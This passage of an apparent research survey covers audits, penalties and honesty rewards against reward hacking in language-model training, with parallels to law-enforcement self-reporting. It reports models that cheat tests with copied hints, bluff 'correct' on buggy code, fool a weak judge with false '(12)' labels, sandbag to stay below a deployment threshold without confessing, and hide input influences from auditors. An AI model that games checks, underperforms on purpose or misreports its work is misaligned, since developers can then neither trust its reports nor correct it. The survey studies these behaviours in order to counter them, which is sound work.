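A policy trained with every pass checked was within about two points of the fewest-passes-first method in each of three runs. The scaled methods therefore did worse because they approximated full checking too noisily, with large corrections in a few groups and none in the rest, not because full checking was a bad target. Directing more of the scaled corrections to groups with few passes recovered 6.8 points of accuracy in one run. But to decide how to distribute those checks, Li and colleagues had first tested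 5,250 passes, more than a full audit of the training run would have required.

For comparison, they also tried choosing the groups knowing which passes were false. This eliminated cheating with 648 checks, so better predictions of where the false passes are could save more than half of the checks currently needed.

### From every accepted answer to one in four

Moya and colleagues, who proved that a training record alone can't reveal false passes, also tested how many audits are enough to correct them. They gave Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, a table of rules for replacing each of six digits with two others. A simple test checked only the last two of the resulting 12 digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false pass. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen examples of right answers, copied hints and failures.

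Without audits, 20 rounds of GRPO raised the share of answers that the quick test accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of right answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Moya and colleagues then audited each accepted answer with a fixed probability. They used the false passes they found to estimate which change to the model's weights would make such answers more likely, and moved the weights in the opposite direction. A second version, projected audit correction, first removes the part of this correction that would change how many answers the quick test accepts. The table shows the share of right answers on test problems, averaged over five runs.

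| Accepted answers audited | Direct correction | Projected correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

When 25% of accepted answers were audited, the projected correction needed 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 when all of them were audited. So few were enough partly because Moya and colleagues made each correction at least as large as the ordinary training update, however many false passes the audits had found. Fewer audits therefore made the correction's direction less precise but did not reduce its size. There was also only one obvious way to cheat, so a few examples showed most of what the correction had to discourage.

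The projected version did not transfer well to Countdown-Code. When Li and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, the original version ruined the policy in one step, so they had to adapt it. With the adapted version, false passes rose to 64.8% in one run, compared with 15.2% for the direct correction. Both methods leave the proxy reward in place, so each ordinary update still reinforces false passes. The projection removes any part of the correction that directly opposes that update, which may be why it did worse.

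### When the model supplies the cheap score

These methods could work less well when a policy judges its own answers than when a program does. Zhou's self-judging model accepted 94% of its answers by the end of training. With a judge that lenient, most groups would consist almost entirely of passes, leaving few groups with a single pass to check. Something similar happened in LeetCode when Li and colleagues only removed the reward from caught answers. As cheating spread, the share of false passes in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the groups with the fewest passes no longer contained more false passes than random groups. The method is therefore likely to work best if a developer starts it before the judge accepts nearly everything.

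A judge can also reject right answers, though Li and colleagues assume the cheap test never does. If a judge accepts 15 of 16 answers, the rejected one gets an advantage of −3.75, while each accepted one gets only +0.25. If the rejected answer was the right one, that error does far more harm than any other in the group. A method that checks only accepted answers would never find it, so a developer would have to check some rejections as well.

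*When Self-Belief Misleads* tested targeted checks on a policy rewarded for matching its own most common answer to each problem. Using true answers for a random 20% of problems had not prevented a collapse, so Wang and colleagues measured how much the true answer would change the advantages in each group of answers. Suppose three of four answers are 12 and the fourth is 15, the right answer. Rewarding the majority reinforces the three wrong answers, and using the true answer instead reverses the sign of every advantage. But if all four answers are 12, they get equal rewards either way, so the true answer doesn't change the advantages.

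Choosing the problems with the largest change raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 35.5% to 39.5%, but this requires knowing the true answers beforehand. Wang and colleagues therefore used the true answers they had already obtained to train a small classifier during the run. It predicted which majority answers were probably right and where a true answer would change the most. They trained the model on the majority answers that seemed reliable, obtained true answers for the most valuable of the remaining problems, and discarded the rest.

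This practical version reached 43.6%, close to the 44.6% from using true answers for every problem. It could beat choosing with full knowledge because the full-knowledge method still trained on the doubtful majority answers it had not replaced. For the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), choosing with full knowledge did no better than choosing at random, but the version that discarded doubtful answers raised accuracy from 22.9% to 25.7%. When Wang and colleagues increased its budget to 40% of problems, it matched training with every true answer.

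## Rewarding honest reports instead of only penalising false ones

Audits and penalties make false reports less attractive, but an authority or developer can also make honest reports more attractive. This may avoid a weakness of penalties. Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* to show that penalising detected cheating can favour hidden cheating, if hiding reduces the cheater's reward by less than the penalty it avoids and still leaves that reward above the one for honest work. Many legal systems reduce penalties for people who report themselves, and some training methods reward a model for accurately describing its own bad answer.

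### A lower fine for those who report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) added self-reporting to Becker's model of crime. If an authority examines each firm with probability *p* and fines violators *F*, a violator that doesn't report itself pays *pF* on average, so a risk-neutral one will report itself if doing so costs *pF* or less. With a 20% chance of examination and a $10,000 fine, the authority can charge self-reporters $2,000. The discount for self-reporting has to be larger when examinations are rarer.

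At exactly *pF*, this leniency neither encourages nor prevents violations, because breaking the rule still costs $2,000 on average. The authority gains because it doesn't have to examine firms that report themselves. If 100 of 1,000 firms break the rule and all of them report it, the authority examines 20% of the other 900, or 180 firms instead of 200. In a version with several offences, the authority most often examines people who report no violation, and never examines those who admit the most harmful one.

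If examinations are sometimes mistaken and every violator reports itself, everyone the authority fines for a false report is innocent. Kaplow and Shavell still find that self-reporting saves more when examinations are unreliable, because the authority then needs more examinations to deter the same number of violations.

Real violators often don't report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell suggest these violators may underestimate the risk, may not know they have broken a rule, or may have reason to think the authority won't catch them. The penalty discount for reporting may also be too small, which Kaplow and Shavell thought was common.

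Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces fines for companies that look for, disclose and correct their own violations, but it still collects the part of the penalty that reflects the company's economic gain. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies. An earlier version of the paper (Toffel and Short, 2008) found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but no evidence among those with worse records. The companies chose whether to disclose, so some may have been improving anyway.

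*Big field, small potatoes* (2004) reported that the typical violation companies disclosed under the policy was minor compared with those that EPA found itself, and more likely to concern reporting than emissions. EPA's terms may partly explain this. A company that saved a lot of money by polluting has to give up those savings when it confesses, so the discount is worth less to it.

### Paying for a verdict that a program can check

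In training, a developer can reward an honest verdict more than a convenient one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how much more is enough. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short program and decides whether it is correct. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but usually can't prove that it has none. The model therefore gets a reward of *b* whenever it answers "correct", without any check, and a reward of *r* for "buggy" only if it also gives an input on which the program fails.

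One program should find the *n*th term, *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, of a sequence that starts at *a* and rises by *d* each time. The buggy version uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, which proves that it has a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov use the word "bluff" for an answer of "correct" when the program is buggy.

A bluff always earns *b*. If the model's proofs of a bug succeed with probability *p*, which here has nothing to do with audits, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

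*pr*/*b* > 1.

With *p* at 0.77, *r* has to be more than about 1.3 times *b*. At 1.2 times, an attempt earns only 0.92*b* on average, so training favours the bluff even though a successful attempt earns more than a bluff does.

Most of the experiments used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A program can check both verdicts exactly, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of *b* for an unproved claim that the statement follows, to imitate the unchecked verdict of "correct" in programming. They trained small models with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the division would move the threshold (to *r* = *b* in their main model). Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty, which they define as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the problems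 where a bluff was possible.

### A checker and a lottery

To test whether the average reward alone determines the outcome, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. An honest verdict received *r* with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the proof was valid. The average reward at the start of training was therefore the same as with the checker. The table shows how many runs on the easier logic task ended with at least 60% honest verdicts.

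| *pr*/*b* at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The checker could restore honesty when the ratio started just below the threshold because it rewarded only valid proofs, so the model got better at producing them. In the runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. Honesty meanwhile fell as low as 6% in one run, but the model still made enough honest attempts for the checker to reinforce. The lottery rewarded invalid proofs as much as valid ones, and the success rate didn't improve.

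A check can therefore both deter false reports and train the skill a model needs to earn reward with honest ones. But the effect is limited, since every run with the checker collapsed at a ratio of 0.80.

The collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of problem apart; the reward had changed their verdicts much more than the information behind them. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training. After the collapse, given one statement that followed from the rules and one that didn't, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

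### The early dip and the cost of paying too much

Honesty can fall at first even when the reward favours it. "Correct" is a bluff on a buggy program but the right answer on a working one, and training on working programs makes the word more likely everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov include this in the condition for a single training step:

*pr*/*b* > 1 + κ,

where κ is the strength of this pull relative to the pull from the buggy programs, and *p* is now an average over the buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. As the model learns to recognise working programs, κ shrinks. In the logic task, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering to between 94% and 98%. In programming, at 1.25, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who looked only at the early results might abandon a reward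 that would have worked.

In the one run that used only buggy programs for training, the dip disappeared. After 10 steps, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set included working ones. But by step 30, it was also calling every working program buggy.

Rewarding an honest "buggy" verdict too heavily has a similar effect, because models start to call working programs buggy too. The table shows the share of working programs that two models called correct, with one run at each ratio.

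| Model | Before training | After 100 steps at a ratio of 2 | After 100 steps at a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, where *r* is roughly four times *b*, the models called about half of the working programs buggy. They also caught 93% and 87% of the buggy ones, so a developer who counted only missed bugs would have thought the training was a success.

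A model can also learn to say "I don't know" because it scores better, even when it could answer correctly. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering raises its average score only if λ is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model with 70.1% accuracy on school mathematics, the limit is about 2.3. In the experiments, such a model kept answering when the penalty was about 3 but almost stopped when it was about 9, although it could have solved most of the problems.

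### Generous, then cut

Bottman and Oblomkov used these results to design a schedule. The developer first trains the model with a high payoff for valid proofs, then lowers the payoff to the intended level once the model succeeds often enough for *pr*/*b* to exceed 1 at that level.

On the easier logic task, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, based on the original success rate. The success rate had risen by then, which made the ratio 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, whereas runs that started at 0.95 first fell to between 6% and 48%. When a lottery replaced the checker during the first 100 steps, the success rate didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

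The schedule made a larger difference on the harder logic task. In its generous phase, only valid proofs were rewarded, and the success rate rose from 66% to 77%. After the reward was cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs that had the lower reward from the start ended between 20% and 47%. All three successful runs continued from the same generously trained model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase works. The experiments also used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and no more than 200 training steps per phase.

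### A reward for grading one's own proof accurately

In those experiments, the model mostly judged programs and statements it had not written. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rewarded a model for judging its own mathematical proofs. They had noticed that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

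The DeepSeek model therefore writes a proof, followed by an analysis of its faults and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier, a language model trained on experts' scores, also scores the proof. If the response follows the required format, its reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score, *s*′ is the model's own score and *m* is a rating of its written analysis. The table gives the reward when the analysis earns full marks (*m* = 1).

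| Verifier's score | Own score of 0 | Own score of 0.5 | Own score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

For any given proof, the model earns the most by matching its own grade to the verifier's score. But honesty about a worthless proof can't earn more than a partly correct proof would, because the worthless one earns at most 0.24 and the partly correct one earns at least 0.38, even if its self-assessment earns nothing. A false top grade for a worthless proof earns nothing, whereas it always earned 1 when the model's own grade was its entire reward.

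The verifier scores every proof in training, so the scheme doesn't need a large penalty. The prompt still contains a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Shao and colleagues don't say whether this sentence affected the results.

The rating *m* closes another loophole. A verifier rewarded only for its score can earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invents the flaws it reports. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Training the verifier with the meta-verifier's ratings raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, without making its scores less accurate. *m* is the same kind of rating, applied to the model's analysis of its own proof.

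This reward favours honest self-reports only if the verifier is right. If the verifier wrongly gives a worthless proof a score of 1, the model earns 0.76 for truthfully giving itself a 0 but can earn the full reward for falsely giving itself a 1. Training then teaches the model to repeat the verifier's mistake. To keep the verifier good enough to grade the improving model, Shao and colleagues had it examine new proofs many times and marked a proof as faulty only if enough analyses found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human annotation entirely.

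The trained model could often recognise its better work. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 attempts, the chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt. The verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the training reward, so the model and the verifier could share errors. But human experts checked the final competition proofs and awarded 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Shao and colleagues did not report a run without the self-assessment reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed to these gains.

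### Confessions with a separate reward

DeepSeek adds the rewards for the proof and the self-assessment together. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that keeps the two rewards separate. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward never affects the reward for the answer.

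A bad answer therefore earns the same reward whether or not the model confesses. Combining the two rewards could teach a model to misbehave in order to have something easy to confess, because it may be easier to prove that an answer broke a rule than that it broke none. OpenAI applies the confession reward only to the text of the confession, so it doesn't directly reinforce the answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to a tip line that rewards people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. This is more generous than the EPA policy, which takes back the economic gain. Confessions therefore don't deter bad answers, and OpenAI presents them as a way to find misbehaviour. If a developer lowered the reward for answers after a confession, the model could again get more reward by denying misbehaviour.

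A model could also try to fool the confession judge, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then has the higher expected reward for the answer. If a false denial also fools the confession judge half the time, a true confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should accept it that often, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

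The argument is weaker when the judge accepts nearly every denial. Zhou's trained model accepted 93% of wrong answers. If a judge accepted false denials at that rate, it would have to accept more than 93% of true confessions for honesty to earn more reward than lying.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of a different length. As training continued, the judge missed more of the failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. A judge that can't count every sentence can still check one that the model has identified as wrong.

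In a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so if it broke an instruction in half of them, it would have left about 9% of its failures unconfessed. A reward for honesty can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed, and according to OpenAI, most of these omissions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

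Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say so plainly instead of expressing uncertainty. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the confession's questions honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

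Rewarding the answer and the confession separately doesn't fully separate the two behaviours, because the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that honesty training could therefore make the answers worse. Its method instead trains a small set of added weights to write the honest report and switches them off while the model answers.

### Why audits should not follow the report

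Even a reward that favours the truth can encourage silence if audits concentrate on what a model reports. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a report, a verifier replaces one part, such as a number in a mathematics problem, and sees whether the answer changes. The model's reward falls by the square of the difference between the reported and measured influence.

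Suppose replacing a number changes the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three replacements. The measured influence can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a truthful report of 0.5 never matches it. The model loses 0.083 on average when the verifier checks that report. If the verifier divides its checks in proportion to reported influence, it never checks a part reported as 0, and the model loses nothing for that part. The model can therefore do better by reporting that nothing influenced it.

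Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for an ideal agent that maximises its expected score, using influences measured in five language models.

| How the verifier chooses what to check | Truthful reports by the ideal agent |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the reported influence | 63.1% |
| 10% of the budget regardless of the report, the rest in proportion to it | about 98% |
| Entirely regardless of the report | 100% |

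Under the first rule, the agent reported the other 36.9% of influences as zero. Adding a bonus for each reported influence that the verifier checked led the agent to claim that irrelevant parts had influenced it. Reserving 10% of the checks worked without increasing the budget, because leaving a part unreported no longer guaranteed that it would go unchecked.

In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the authority instead checks people who report no violation. A developer who mainly audits the answers a model marks as doubtful could teach it to stop expressing doubt, unless the developer also audits some of the confident answers.

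Zhang and colleagues also gave real models a choice of reports. When the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide influences under the proportional rule and to tell the truth when the checks didn't depend on the report. When the prompt only described the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. These experiments didn't change the models' weights, but in training, the proportional rule could reinforce silence about influences even in a model that didn't understand the rule.
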